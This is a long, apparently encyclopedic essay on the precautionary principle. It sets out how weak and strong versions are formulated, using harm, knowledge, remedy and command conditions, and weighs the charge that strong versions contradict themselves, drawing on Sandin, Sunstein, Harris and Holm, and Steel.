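# Strong and weak precautionary principles: how they are formulated and whether they are coherent

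## What a precautionary principle says and how its parts can be set

A precautionary principle is a rule that permits or requires people to act against a serious threat to health or the environment before researchers have established that the threat is real. People usually sum it up as "better safe than sorry". Since the 1980s governments have written precautionary principles into agreements on marine pollution, biodiversity and climate change. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) traces the idea back at least to German environmental legislation of the 1970s.

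Part of the motive for a precautionary principle is that regulators often disregarded possible harms because nobody had proved the causal connection, and by the time proof arrived it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos and lung disease. Precaution in this sense differs from prevention, which is action against a harm when the evidence for it is conclusive. Sandin and colleagues treat the lack of full proof as a prerequisite for applying a precautionary principle.

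The precautionary principle has no settled wording. In *Precautions & nature*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts at least twenty definitions and finds them mutually incompatible. Philosophers have mostly worked from two texts.

### The Rio and Wingspread texts

Governments adopted the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* in June 1992. Under its Principle 15, states shall widely apply "the precautionary approach" according to their capabilities. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", they may not use lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

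The other text comes from a three-day meeting in January 1998 at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation, where the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists. Their statement appears in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). It says that "precautionary measures should be taken" when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. It also puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent and requires an open, democratic process that examines every alternative, including no action.

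Commentators usually count Rio as the weak text and Wingspread as the strong one, and the wording supports this. Rio covers only serious or irreversible damage and considers only cost-effective measures, whereas Wingspread covers any harm and has no cost-effectiveness limit. The most important difference is that Rio only rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay, while Wingspread holds that somebody should act. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that a person who takes no precautions fully complies with the Rio sentence, as long as the excuse is something other than scientific uncertainty. A ministry could therefore comply while leaving a suspect pesticide on the market because the alternatives are expensive, because it wants farmers' votes, or without giving any reason.

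Principle 15 opens by saying that states "shall" apply "the precautionary approach", which looks like a command, but the only explanation of that approach is the sentence about inadmissible reasons. MacLeod, in *Unifying the Precautionary Principle*, reads that sentence as a call for direct regulatory action against serious or irreversible harm, though a weaker call than some others, but the grammar seems to count against this reading.

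"Weak" and "strong" are used for two different contrasts. Sandin and colleagues separate argumentative versions of the principle from prescriptive ones. An argumentative version only rules out arguing that lack of certainty justifies inaction. They class the Rio sentence as argumentative and describe it as "a restriction on dialogue". A prescriptive version specifies what people must do when its conditions hold. Julian Morris drew the same distinction in 2000, calling argumentative versions "weak" and prescriptive ones "strong". Sandin and colleagues reject these labels because the difference is one of kind rather than degree. Even a very strict ban on an argument does not require anyone to act.

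The difference between prescriptive and argumentative versions has some practical importance. Sandin and colleagues note that the European Chemical Industry Council had a prescriptive version in 1995 and had moved to an argumentative one by 1999. An argumentative version would understandably appeal to a regulated industry. Sandin and colleagues find such versions of little philosophical interest, since most people already regard an argument from ignorance as a fallacy.

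Prescriptive versions of the principle differ in strength. A United Nations resolution of 1982, which MacLeod classes as very strong, would halt any activity whose potential adverse effects nobody fully understands. A British government white paper of 1990, quoted as an illustration in Carter and Peterson's *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, is much weaker. It applies precaution particularly where there are "good grounds" for judging that cheap, prompt action may avoid costlier damage later, or that delay may bring irreversible effects.

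Critics of the principle tend to merge the two contrasts. They use "weak" for the argumentative claim that uncertainty does not justify inaction in the face of serious threats, and "strong" for the prescriptive and demanding claim that people must take precautions against any scientifically plausible and serious hazard. Sunstein describes a continuum from versions "to which no reasonable person could object", including Rio, to versions that would require a fundamental rethinking of regulatory policy. The continuum is convenient, but it obscures the difference between ruling out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction and requiring action.

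### Four slots or three

Comparing prescriptive versions requires some account of their parts. In 1999 the philosopher Per Sandin proposed that most of them fit one conditional: if there is (1) a threat that is (2) uncertain, then (3) some kind of action (4) is mandatory. He called the parts the threat, uncertainty, action and command dimensions. It is easier to follow the later debate with slightly more descriptive names:

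- The **harm condition** is the kind of damage that triggers the principle.
- The **knowledge condition** is how well supported the link between activity and damage must be.
- The **remedy** is the measure that the principle calls for, from further study to a ban.
- The **command** is the force with which it prescribes the remedy, from permitted to mandatory.

Sandin (2004), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Concept of Precaution*, observes that the phrases in the slots vary greatly while the structure, which he also finds in the Wingspread text, stays much the same. The phrases differ in strength and precision. "Cancer in humans", for example, is narrower and less vague than "harm". Within three years, ministers of the North Sea states greatly lowered the evidence needed to meet the knowledge condition. In 1987 they declared that precaution "may require action" before absolutely clear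 scientific evidence had established a causal link. In 1990 they wrote of taking action even with no scientific evidence to prove a causal link. They also dropped "may require", which made the command stronger.

In his thesis, *The precautionary principle*, Sandin proposes the conditional as a format for negotiations, so that parties who disagree about "precaution" can find out which part of the conditional they disagree about.

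A precautionary principle can prescribe remedies other than a ban. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the damage while the activity continues, and arranging in advance to repair damage afterwards. On Sandin's analysis, however, an action is a precaution against some harm only if the agent intends to prevent the harm, does not believe that it is certain or highly probable without the action, and has good reasons for thinking that the harm might occur and that the action will help prevent it. Sandin imagines a well-informed factory worker who dances at the gates every morning to placate the spirits in a hazardous chemical. The worker intends the dance as a precaution, but it is not one because the worker has no good reason to think it will help.

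Neil Manson's analysis of 2002, as Turner and Hartzell report it, has three parts: a damage condition, a knowledge condition about the causal connection between activity and damage, and a remedy. Carter and Peterson write the same structure with letters. If D (the damage condition) and E (the epistemic, or knowledge, condition) both hold, then the principle prescribes R (the remedy):

D and E → R

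Manson produces different principles by filling in the three parts differently. One of them, the "catastrophe principle", which he formulates in order to argue against it, requires a remedy whenever a catastrophe is merely possible.

Sandin's harm condition, knowledge condition and remedy correspond to Manson's three parts. Sandin adds a fourth, the command, which affects whether a principle can contradict itself. A principle can consistently permit both banning a substance and leaving it on sale, but it cannot consistently require both. A version that only permits its remedy is therefore hard to show incoherent, though it gives little guidance.

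In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel deliberately leaves out the fourth dimension, degree of obligation. He works with an adjustable "tripod" of knowledge condition, harm condition and recommended precaution, and builds a theory for choosing among the settings. He thinks that what a precautionary principle recommends in some context is a separate question from whether anybody ought to follow it there, and that the recommendation has to be clear first. This order is sensible for constructing a theory. The fourth dimension still seems worth keeping for reading treaties, because "may require action" and "shall take action" are different commitments even when every other word is the same.

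### A suspect food additive

Sandin and colleagues use an imaginary food additive, R&D Orange No. 17, to discuss the charge that precaution is absolutist. An additive of this sort also shows how the settings work. Suppose that one animal study has linked an orange colouring to tumours, that nobody has data on people, and that a duller substitute is available. A regulator might write any of these rules:

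| | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution rule | Cancer | Some scientific evidence | Replace the additive if feasible | Mandatory |
| Ban rule | Cancer | Bare possibility | Ban the additive | Mandatory |
| Label rule | Any harm to health | Bare possibility | Print a warning | Mandatory |

The substitution rule and the ban rule adapt two samples that Steel gives for irreversible harm in general.

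The ban rule is stronger than the substitution rule. It requires less evidence, so it applies to every additive the substitution rule covers and many more, and it prescribes a harsher response in each case. Lowering the threshold of harm would strengthen it further. If the ban rule covered any harm to health, it would also ban colourings that might give a few people a rash.

Neither the label rule nor the substitution rule is stronger overall. The label rule is stronger in its harm and knowledge conditions, because it would apply to a colouring that might cause rashes but that no study has linked to cancer, and the substitution rule would not. The substitution rule is stronger in its remedy, because it takes the colouring with the tumour study out of the food, while the label rule only requires a label on the packet.

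In general, one version is stronger than another if it is at least as demanding in every slot and more demanding in at least one. This is a partial order, so it leaves some pairs unranked. A complete ranking would require deciding how much extra required evidence offsets a harsher remedy, and the slots don't settle that. Even the options for a single slot may not form a scale. Turner and Hartzell point out that one can fill the harm condition with "the environment" or with "human health", and the resulting principles can conflict, as they might over genetically modified crops that relieve hunger but threaten ecosystems.

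MacLeod reaches a similar view from the legal texts. He uses separate scales for direct regulation, shifting the burden of proof and changing scientific method, and he criticises the legal scholar Harald Hohmann for placing a reversed burden of proof at the far end of a single scale. Requiring a producer to show that a colouring is safe may lead to a ban but isn't itself a ban, and the requirement can be mild or severe depending on how much safety the producer has to show.

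In the original example, R&D Orange No. 17 carries a cancer risk of one in 10¹⁹ over a seventy-year life. The ban rule applies to it because cancer is possible, and critics have this absurd result in mind when they call precaution absolutist. Sandin and colleagues reply that they know of no authoritative formulation with so low a knowledge condition. The substitution rule requires "some scientific evidence", but that phrase does not settle whether the rule applies when toxicologists have excellent evidence that the probability is minute.

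Carter and Peterson trace the problem to the knowledge condition, which combines the strength of the evidence for a causal claim with the probability stated in that claim. A regulator might know for certain that one activity has a modest chance of wiping out a species of salmon, but have only weak justification for believing that another activity has a high chance of doing so. A knowledge condition that specifies only a single grade of evidence doesn't determine which case better justifies a restriction, so a careful drafter would have to set both the strength of evidence and the probability.

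### Whether the slots make the principle clear

Turner and Hartzell doubt that anyone can specify the principle's parts in a way that is both clear and plausible. They try to repair the Wingspread sentence. Its passive "should be taken" leaves open who must act and who pays, so they assign the duty to whoever does or contributes to the risky activity. It is then unclear whether a shopper who buys unlabelled genetically modified food contributes to it. The sentence also leaves the measures open, so they require the agent to take whatever measures the agent judges most effective. But an agent who doesn't understand the causal relations can hardly tell which measures those are, and this version sets no upper limit on precaution. If they add that the measures must be the most cost-effective available, the agent seems to need the same cost-benefit analysis whose shortcomings the principle was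 supposed to make up for.

They argue that a stricter knowledge condition does not easily solve the problem, because a principle that requires good evidence no longer applies in the uncertain cases it was written for. They conclude that making the principle more precise makes it less plausible, and they suspect that it is plausible only because it is vague.

Sandin and colleagues had answered a simpler form of the complaint two years earlier. They concede that the principle is to some extent poorly defined. They don't defend it by arguing that rival rules are no better, partly because years of court cases and official guidance have given some rivals a settled meaning. They answer that the four slots show a drafter what to specify: the types of hazard, the level of evidence short of full certainty, the measures, and the force of the recommendation. Most formulations leave out the level of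 evidence, but drafters can supply it, as Swedish chemicals legislation did in 1985 by requiring a "reasonable scientific foundation". Legislators often leave courts to interpret phrases no more precise than that.

This addresses vagueness but does not fully answer Turner and Hartzell, who worry about what happens once someone has filled the slots. Their evidence is fairly narrow, though. They examine one formulation and successive repairs to it, each of which keeps the phrase "threats of harm" and lets the agent choose the measure. The substitution rule for food additives specifies both the harm and the remedy, so a producer doesn't have to work out which precaution is most effective, and the rule doesn't seem absurd. It still needs a better knowledge condition. Turner and Hartzell do seem to have found a real gap, since neither Sandin's four slots nor Manson's three parts cover who must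 act.

### Rules for deciding, for procedure and for evidence

Turner and Hartzell also complain that nobody has been clear enough about what kind of principle the precautionary principle is. They allow that vagueness may even help if it serves only to unite people who care about the environment and distrust cost-benefit analysis. Steel and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy both sort the more serious uses by function.

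A precautionary principle used as a decision rule selects among concrete policies, such as banning the orange colouring, replacing it or labelling it. The four slots suit this use best, and Sandin and colleagues claim only that most prescriptive versions have them. A principle used as a procedural requirement constrains how authorities reach their decision but leaves the choice of policy open. Rio's exclusion of an argument is a requirement of this kind, as are the parts of the Wingspread Statement about the burden of proof and the participation of affected parties. The Wingspread Statement therefore contains more than the decision rule that philosophers usually quote from it.

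The principle can also serve as a rule about evidence, for instance one that requires a high standard of proof before anyone accepts a new technology as safe. Toxicologists who followed such a rule would treat wrongly clearing the colouring as a worse mistake than raising a false alarm. John Harris and Søren Holm object, according to the encyclopedia, that people who systematically discount evidence on one side will end up with distorted beliefs, and that the damage to science may outweigh the harm avoided. Stephen John's work suggests the reply that science done for regulators aims to reduce harm and may properly use different standards from science that aims only at truth. This reply is plausible for a safety agency deciding what to accept for regulation, but much less so for a toxicology textbook.

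The best-known criticism of the principle, which Steel calls the dilemma objection, is that weak versions are true but trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. The same critics argue that strong versions are incoherent, because regulations also carry some risk of harm, so the principle often rules out the steps it recommends.

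## Checking whether a strong version contradicts itself

Critics use "incoherence" for three different faults. A principle might forbid every option, including doing nothing. It might both require and forbid the same remedy. Or it might lead to an endless regress, in which every experiment must first be shown safe by an earlier one, so none may ever be run.

A principle that forbids every option can easily end up requiring and forbidding the same remedy. If a ministry must either allow a pesticide or ban it, a rule against allowing it in effect requires a ban. If the rule also forbids the ban, it contradicts itself. A regress is a different fault, because a principle that stops every step of a research programme still gives clear and consistent instructions, even if they are terrible.

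The usual definitions do not contradict themselves, because none tells people both to take precautions and not to take them, as Ahteensuu (2007) points out in *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms*. The problem arises when someone applies the principle. The philosopher Gary Comstock, whom Ahteensuu quotes, claims that it commits its adherents both to developing genetically modified (GM) crops and to not developing them, presumably because going without the crops might also do severe damage. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, examines Martin Peterson's separate argument that the principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice.

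### Catastrophes that are merely possible

Manson's catastrophe principle has the weakest knowledge condition there can be, since the mere possibility of a catastrophe triggers the remedy, which for simplicity is treated here as a ban. Manson objects, in Turner and Hartzell's summary, that for all anyone knows the ban might also lead to catastrophe. Burning fossil fuel might end humankind by overheating the planet, but giving it up might do so through economic collapse followed by nuclear war. The principle then forbids both burning fossil fuel and giving it up.

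Manson compares this with the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal recommended Christian belief as a precaution, since the mere possibility of eternal punishment for unbelief outweighs anything a believer gives up. The objection is that other gods are possible too, including one who rewards people for fitting their beliefs to the evidence and punishes those who believe in order to be safe. The mere possibility of infinite loss then counts against every belief, including Pascal's.

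The objection seems decisive against a knowledge condition this low. Adding more options doesn't help, because anyone can imagine a disaster following from any of them. Manson and another critic, McKinney, raised the same objection to absolutist readings in general. Sandin and colleagues illustrate it with somebody who might cause a world war either by taking tomorrow off or by going to work.

### Risks on both sides of a regulation

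Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, criticizes a more realistic strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. He adds a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility, so worry alone isn't enough to require regulation. He argues that there are still three ways regulation can create risks that pass this threshold.

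- Regulation can remove benefits. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs, but it also keeps good drugs from people who need them.
- It can bring in substitute risks. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal, and the replacements for asbestos have dangers of their own.
- It costs money, and poorer people tend to be less healthy.

Sunstein's example of arsenic in drinking water shows how the third route works. In the worst case, a limit of 50 parts per billion might lead to more than 100 deaths a year. A limit of 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one death range from $7 million to $50 million, with $15 million from one of the more careful studies. At those rates, the stricter limit would itself cause about 4 to 29 deaths a year, or about 13 using the $15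 million estimate. A rule against any small risk of significant harm therefore forbids both limits and, in the words of *Precautions & nature*, "bans what it simultaneously mandates".

The evidence for the three routes is not equally good. It is fairly clear that coal plants would replace some nuclear ones. The link between regulatory spending and deaths is much less certain, and Sunstein acknowledges that researchers dispute both the effect and its mechanism. His argument requires only that reasonable people believe in the link, because he sets the knowledge condition so low. A stricter condition could exclude the deaths from lost income while still counting the risks of coal. His claim that the principle also blocks every policy between regulating and not regulating holds only if each of those policies carries a risk, which his examples don't establish.

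### The regress in genetically modified plants

In *Extending Human Lifespan and the Precautionary Paradox*, Harris and Holm (2002) respond to the bioethicist Walter Glannon, who had urged a pause before the broad development of life-extending technology because he worried that the technology could leave people with shorter and more diseased lives. Harris and Holm argue that pauses also harm people, since thousands go on dying of sickle cell disease while scientists hold back from genetic interventions against it. They call this "the paradox of precaution".

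Harris and Holm's own formulation, PP1, applies when an activity threatens harm to health or the environment that is serious, irreversible and irremediable. People must then take measures that "effectively prevent the possibility of harm", such as a moratorium or a prohibition, even if the causal link is weak and the harm unlikely. Harris and Holm derive PP1 from a broader formula, which they call fairly weak, and infer that refuting it refutes every stronger version. But PP1's remedy is harsher than Wingspread's, which leaves the measures open, so the refutation doesn't apply to every version that people ordinarily call strong.

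They apply the regress argument to a simpler rule, which requires precautionary measures against any credible threat of such harm. Before farmers grow a GM crop commercially, it seems sensible to run large field trials to see whether its genes spread to other plants. The rule forbids those trials because the genes might spread. It also forbids small trials and, in turn, growing the plants in laboratories. Uncertainty was greatest before anybody had made a GM plant, when researchers had theoretical models of harm but no data. Researchers who obeyed the rule would never have produced the data needed to test those models.

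The argument is weakest when it moves from the field to the laboratory, because a few plants in a sealed room can't do the damage that thousands of hectares can. If the harm condition requires serious harm from the experiment itself, the rule may permit laboratory work while forbidding commercial planting. Scientists restricted recombinant DNA research in a similarly selective way. In July 1974 eleven researchers asked their colleagues to put off two types of experiment. They used the moratorium to assess the dangers, and scientists resumed the work with agreed safeguards after a conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

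Harris and Holm also object to requiring an activity's proponent to prove it safe, because such a proof would have to cover every future instance of the activity, and nobody can examine those. Ahteensuu agrees that a complete reversal of the burden of proof is unreasonable. The objection counts against the Wingspread Statement if "proof" there means conclusive proof, since the rule would then block everything. But some producers could meet the requirement if "proof" means ordinary scientific evidence of safety.

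### Thresholds and the pesticide case

An obvious repair is to raise the knowledge condition. Besides a required level of evidence, Sandin and colleagues suggest a de minimis threshold, a probability below which regulators ignore a possible harm. The US Food and Drug Administration adopted the idea in the early 1980s to avoid enforcing a law that banned all cancer-causing food additives, however small the risk.

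A de minimis threshold easily excludes R&D Orange No. 17, whose cancer risk is one in 10¹⁹. If ten billion people ate it all their lives, the expected number of cancers would be one billionth. Regulators can apply the threshold without an exact probability, as long as they can tell whether the probability falls below it. Sandin and colleagues expect supporters of precaution to choose a lower threshold than their opponents, but leave open how to set it.

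The repair also deals with Manson's example, since no evidence supports the imagined chain from a day off to a world war. It works less well when there is decent evidence of harm on both sides. Sandin and colleagues mention pesticides in a developing country, where spraying may damage the environment and a ban may lead to crop failure and famine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pesticide has a 5% chance of causing serious harm and a ban has a 2% chance of causing famine. The evidence for both figures is equally good, and the rule rejects any option whose chance of serious harm reaches the threshold.

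| Threshold | Use the pesticide (5%) | Ban it (2%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Reject | Reject | No option left |
| 3% | Reject | Accept | Ban |
| 6% | Accept | Accept | The rule does not choose |

The rule prohibits both options at a 1% threshold but only the pesticide at 3%, which removes the conflict. If a new study put the chance of famine at 4%, however, the 3% threshold would prohibit both options again. Steel makes the general objection that incoherence returns whenever the harmful effects of the precaution reach the required level of evidence. The ministry could raise its threshold to 4.5%, but it would then be choosing the threshold to get a verdict, after comparing the two risks in some other way.

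A third option, such as a safer pesticide with a 0.5% chance of serious harm, would pass even the 1% threshold, so a strict rule need not paralyse anyone who has good alternatives. The 3% rule is consistent but may not be wise, because it takes no account of how much worse a famine might be than the damage from spraying.

### Context, framing and duties

Sandin replied to Harris and Holm that a precaution is always against some particular danger. In his example, as Steel reports it, surgeons give patients antibiotics before an operation as a precaution against infection. Excessive use of antibiotics may breed resistant bacteria, but in this context they are not a precaution against that. Sandin argues that the principle doesn't give contradictory advice if people interpret it in context.

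This is a reasonable account of the word "precaution", but it doesn't seem to solve the problem for a decision rule. Steel objects that nobody has a good reason to decide in a context that leaves out plausible and significant harms of the proposed action. A hospital setting its antibiotics policy, for example, should consider resistance. He adds that the reply helps critics such as Sunstein, who think the principle looks workable only because people focus on one threat at a time.

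In *Reply to Sandin*, Holm answers that PP1 already specifies the precaution, the kind of threat and, at least implicitly, the evidence. He argues that a narrower context would not stop the regress with GM plants, because a rule confined to environmental damage would still block each step. Requiring a "reasonable scientific foundation" would not help either, he argues, because researchers had reasonable grounds for concern even before the first GM plant, though these came from extrapolation. Holm may well be right about the evidence, but he does not show that every laboratory step threatened serious harm. PP1 does specify the evidence it requires, but it sets that requirement very low. Sandin can accept that PP1 fails and still defend a version with a stricter knowledge condition.

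Holm also denies that critics invented the absolutist readings. He cites the 1992 convention on the Baltic Sea, which calls for preventive measures when there is "reason to assume" that substances may create hazards to health, harm ecosystems, damage amenities or interfere with other legitimate uses of the sea. This harm condition is very broad, but "reason to assume" requires more than a bare possibility, and "preventive measures" need not mean bans, so the text is less absolutist than Holm suggests.

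Sandin and colleagues attribute the problem to framing. Someone who looks at crop protection alone may reach a different decision from someone who also considers nutrition, and this happens with any decision rule, including the maximisation of expected utility. They recommend using a wider frame and applying the principle to the precautions it prescribes. Steel replies that the critics' objection concerns conflict within a single frame. In the pesticide case, the wider frame itself produces the conflict, because the ministry considers both the spraying and the famine, and at a 1% threshold the rule prohibits both options, whereas maximising expected utility would at least rank them.

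Other defenders appeal to the common belief that a negative duty, to refrain from doing harm, is weightier than a positive duty to do good. If so, avoiding the harm from a pesticide might matter more than providing the food it protects. Steel answers that regulating is also an action, taken by the government. The duty not to cause famine by banning the pesticide would then be negative, and the duty to protect people from the manufacturer would be positive, so the distinction would count against regulating. The defence seems to work better when the principle applies to the manufacturer, who can refrain from selling the product, but most precautionary principles are meant mainly to justify regulation.

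### Unequal harms and competing priorities

Sunstein's argument shows that there are risks on both sides, but not that they are equal. A defender could reply that in a case like global warming, inaction is far riskier than action. Sunstein calls this reply a step towards a sensible but substantial refashioning of the principle, in which officials weigh the risks according to the facts. He seems to think that little of the strong principle would then remain.

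A drafter can make a contradiction less likely without asking anyone to weigh every cost and benefit, by raising the harm condition to catastrophe and keeping a moderate knowledge condition. By Sunstein's figures, warming might reach 4.5°C by 2100 and cost well over $5 trillion a year. Under the Kyoto Protocol, most industrial countries were to cut emissions to 6–8% below their 1990 levels. Those cuts would be expensive, but the rule would not apply to them without decent evidence that they could also be catastrophic. Governments can also repeal a costly regulation, whereas a collapse could be irreversible, and a 1% yearly chance of such a collapse adds up to about 63% over a century.

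The reply fails when both harms are similarly severe. Nuclear power could cause a catastrophic accident, and the coal that replaces it could worsen global warming, so a rule against activities that might plausibly cause a catastrophe could forbid both.

Official documents mainly use the principle to evaluate incomplete scientific evidence, a more modest role than this debate suggests. The European Commission's communication of 2000 requires "reasonable grounds for concern" and calls for as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. It also calls on authorities to examine costs and benefits and to review their measures as the science changes. Suppose that nanoparticles in pig feed have caused liver cancer in some pigs, and that baby creams contain the same particles. Toxicologists have found no absorption through healthy skin but have no data on infected skin. The evidence is too weak for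 them to accept as a scientific fact that the creams are dangerous, but under the principle an agency can reasonably act on the data directly and withdraw the creams until it knows more.

Used in this way, the principle does not determine which harm should come first, so other rules have to. In 2018 the General Court of the European Union upheld restrictions on several pesticides and described the principle as requiring authorities to put health, safety and the environment before economic interests. This ranking settles a conflict between health and profit, but not one between two risks to health. Some cancer treatments can cause cancer, for example, and banning an insecticide can allow malaria to spread. In these cases the principle must be combined with another decision principle that weighs the competing harms. This concedes part of Sunstein's point, though the principle is still useful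 in other conflicts.

### Which settings leave a conflict

The knowledge condition determines how often conflicts arise. If it accepts bare possibilities, a mandatory ban rule forbids every option in every case, as Manson's argument shows. If it sets a real threshold of evidence, the rule contradicts itself only where every available option carries a well-supported risk of the relevant harm. A stricter harm condition makes such cases rarer still and stops the regress wherever early experiments are too small or too well contained to do serious damage.

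Whether a strong version contradicts itself depends just as much on the remedy it requires. A rule that requires a warning label on the pesticide and a food reserve in case of crop failure can respond to both dangers. Supporters often make this point by saying that precautions should be proportionate to the threat. Steel thinks proportionality is the key to the problem, but notes that a mild precaution may also have harmful effects that trigger the principle. Pointing out that precautions need not be bans therefore does not fully solve the problem.

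Weakening the command also removes the contradiction. In discussing whether the principle is too vague, Ahteensuu quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that a principle gives a reason for a decision without settling it. On this view, a regulator can have one reason to ban a pesticide and another not to, without contradiction. Holm would say that this turns the principle into a rule of thumb, and it does give up the claim that precaution is mandatory.

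Ahteensuu proposes to remove the contradiction by keeping the requirement to take precautions but limiting it to measures that do not plausibly impose an unacceptable risk to health or the environment. If a 2% chance of famine is unacceptable, banning the pesticide is no longer a permissible precaution, so the rule no longer both requires and forbids the ban. Steel's consistency requirement, that a version of the principle must not recommend against its own remedy, has a similar effect. If every available measure fails the test, however, the principle is consistent but gives the ministry no recommendation.

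## Steel's procedure for choosing a version

Steel's 2015 book describes a way to choose a wording of the precautionary principle for each decision, instead of defending a single wording. The consistency requirement is one part of this procedure. Steel is mainly concerned with decisions where someone, often an influential party, stands to gain soon from an activity whose harm is uncertain or distant. For these decisions, he gives the principle three parts.

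The meta-precautionary principle bars people from using uncertainty as a reason not to act on a serious environmental threat. It restricts which rules a water authority can use to set an arsenic limit, excluding those that let scientific uncertainty block action. It does not determine whether the limit should be 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion. Steel considers this principle the most fundamental of the three parts because it constrains how people use the other two.

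The tripod consists of an adjustable harm condition, knowledge condition and remedy. Steel calls each way of specifying these three parts a version of the precautionary principle.

Proportionality is the idea that the aggressiveness of a remedy should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. Steel makes this more precise by dividing it into consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that a version of the principle not recommend against its own remedy. Efficiency requires decision-makers to prefer the less costly of the remedies that pass the consistency test.

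The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises how Steel chooses a version. With efficiency added as the last step, the procedure is:

1. Choose a safety target, and define the harm condition as a failure to meet it.
2. Take the least demanding knowledge condition that still gives a consistent version.
3. Choose the cheapest remedy that this version consistently recommends.

In the second step, Steel lowers the knowledge condition only as far as consistency allows. A lower condition lets people act on earlier evidence, which the meta-precautionary principle favours, but if the condition is too low, the side effects of the remedy will also meet it. Since consistency depends on the remedy, anyone taking this step must already have some candidate remedies in mind, so the second and third steps overlap in practice.

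### Climate change and the carbon tax

In *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*, Boyer (2019) quotes a version that Steel favours. (Boyer is the Boyer-Kassem who examined Peterson's incoherence argument.) Under it, people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if it can lead to a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. Greenhouse gas emissions clearly qualify, because the mechanism is at least plausible and Steel considers severe harm to many millions of people, which could result, catastrophic.

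The version must then pass the consistency test for a particular remedy, such as a carbon tax. Manson, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that Steel puts the cost of an effective tax at 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050. Steel finds little reason to think this would be an economic catastrophe. If the world economy grows by 2% a year, a loss of 3.5% is less than two years' growth. The version therefore recommends the tax without also recommending against it.

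This result depends on the knowledge condition:

| Knowledge condition | Do emissions meet it? | Does the carbon tax meet it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere possibility of catastrophe | Yes | Yes | The version recommends both for and against the tax |
| Scientifically plausible mechanism | Yes | No | The version recommends the tax |
| Conclusive proof of catastrophe | No | No | The version does not apply |

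If a version of the principle requires only that harm be possible, it rules out its own remedy, because anyone can imagine a chain of events from a carbon tax to economic collapse and war, much as Manson did for giving up fossil fuel. If it requires conclusive proof, it is consistent but doesn't call for action until it is probably too late, which is the kind of delay the meta-precautionary principle is meant to prevent. A plausible mechanism is the least demanding of these conditions that gives a consistent version.

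The test can also rule out some remedies. An immediate ban on all fossil fuel would probably fail it, because there is an obvious mechanism by which the ban could leave millions of people without food or heating. The procedure then selects among the remaining remedies by efficiency. A token tax would be cheaper than an effective one, but it would miss the safety target, so it presumably does not count as a remedy.

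### The invasion of Iraq

Steel also applies the consistency test outside environmental policy, to the US invasion of Iraq in 2003. An essay in the London Review of Books (2004) argued that Tony Blair's case for the war could be put in precautionary terms: the danger was uncertain but potentially catastrophic, so the burden of proof lay with those who played it down. Steel argues that if no version of the precautionary principle can consistently recommend the invasion, the principle cannot justify it. He states this as a conditional, but he evidently expects the invasion to fail the test.

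Presumably, a version that justified the invasion would have to accept thin evidence about Iraqi weapons. It would then also recommend against invading, because there is much better evidence that an invasion can kill a great many people.

This is convincing as long as the harm condition covers deaths in war, but Steel allows drafters to adjust the harm condition. Suppose they define the harm as Saddam Hussein acquiring a nuclear weapon. There is no plausible mechanism by which overthrowing him would lead to that, so this version would recommend the invasion without inconsistency. The claim that no version could do so therefore seems too strong, unless something prevents people from choosing a harm condition to suit the remedy they already want. One could object that a reasonable safety target has to include the lives of Iraqis, but that is an ethical argument about the target and doesn't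 follow from the consistency requirement.

### Whether the meta-principle is trivial

The meta-precautionary principle can be criticized as trivial because it is close to the weak version. Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could object to the weak version, and even Sandin and colleagues find it of little philosophical interest.

Steel answers that the meta-precautionary principle excludes a method that many people do support, exclusive reliance on cost-benefit analysis. Under that method, regulators may take a precaution only if somebody can show that its expected benefits outweigh its expected costs. To calculate an expected benefit, analysts multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. If toxicologists cannot say how likely a chemical is to cause birth defects, the analysts have no figure for the benefit of banning it. They may know what the ban would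 cost the manufacturer, but nobody can show that the ban is worthwhile, so the chemical stays on sale.

Governments have come close to adopting such a rule. Manson mentions an executive order Ronald Reagan signed in February 1981, which required a cost-benefit analysis of all new federal regulations before approval. If agencies may regulate only when the analysis favours regulation, the order conflicts with the meta-precautionary principle, so not everybody already accepts that principle.

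A supporter of cost-benefit analysis could reply that analysts can always use their best guess. If they guess that the chemical has a 2% chance of doing $10 billion of damage, the expected benefit of a fully effective ban is $200 million. They can compare this with the ban's cost, so they aren't paralysed. Steel's argument therefore seems to exclude only cost-benefit analysis that requires well-supported figures. That is still enough to answer the charge of triviality, though it leaves open whether guessing would be better or worse than a precautionary rule.

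Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, suggests that cost-benefit analysis is preferable where people know the probabilities and outcomes fairly well, and a precautionary rule where the evidence is opaque but substantial harm is a real possibility. Having a probability is not always enough to justify cost-benefit analysis. Hopster imagines a climate projection that gives the West Antarctic ice sheet an 18% chance of starting to collapse by 2050, based on a model that may be inadequate. This case fits Steel's definition of scientific uncertainty as the lack of a model whose predictions for the task are empirically well confirmed. Under that definition, there can be a good deal of uncertainty even when somebody has calculated a probability.

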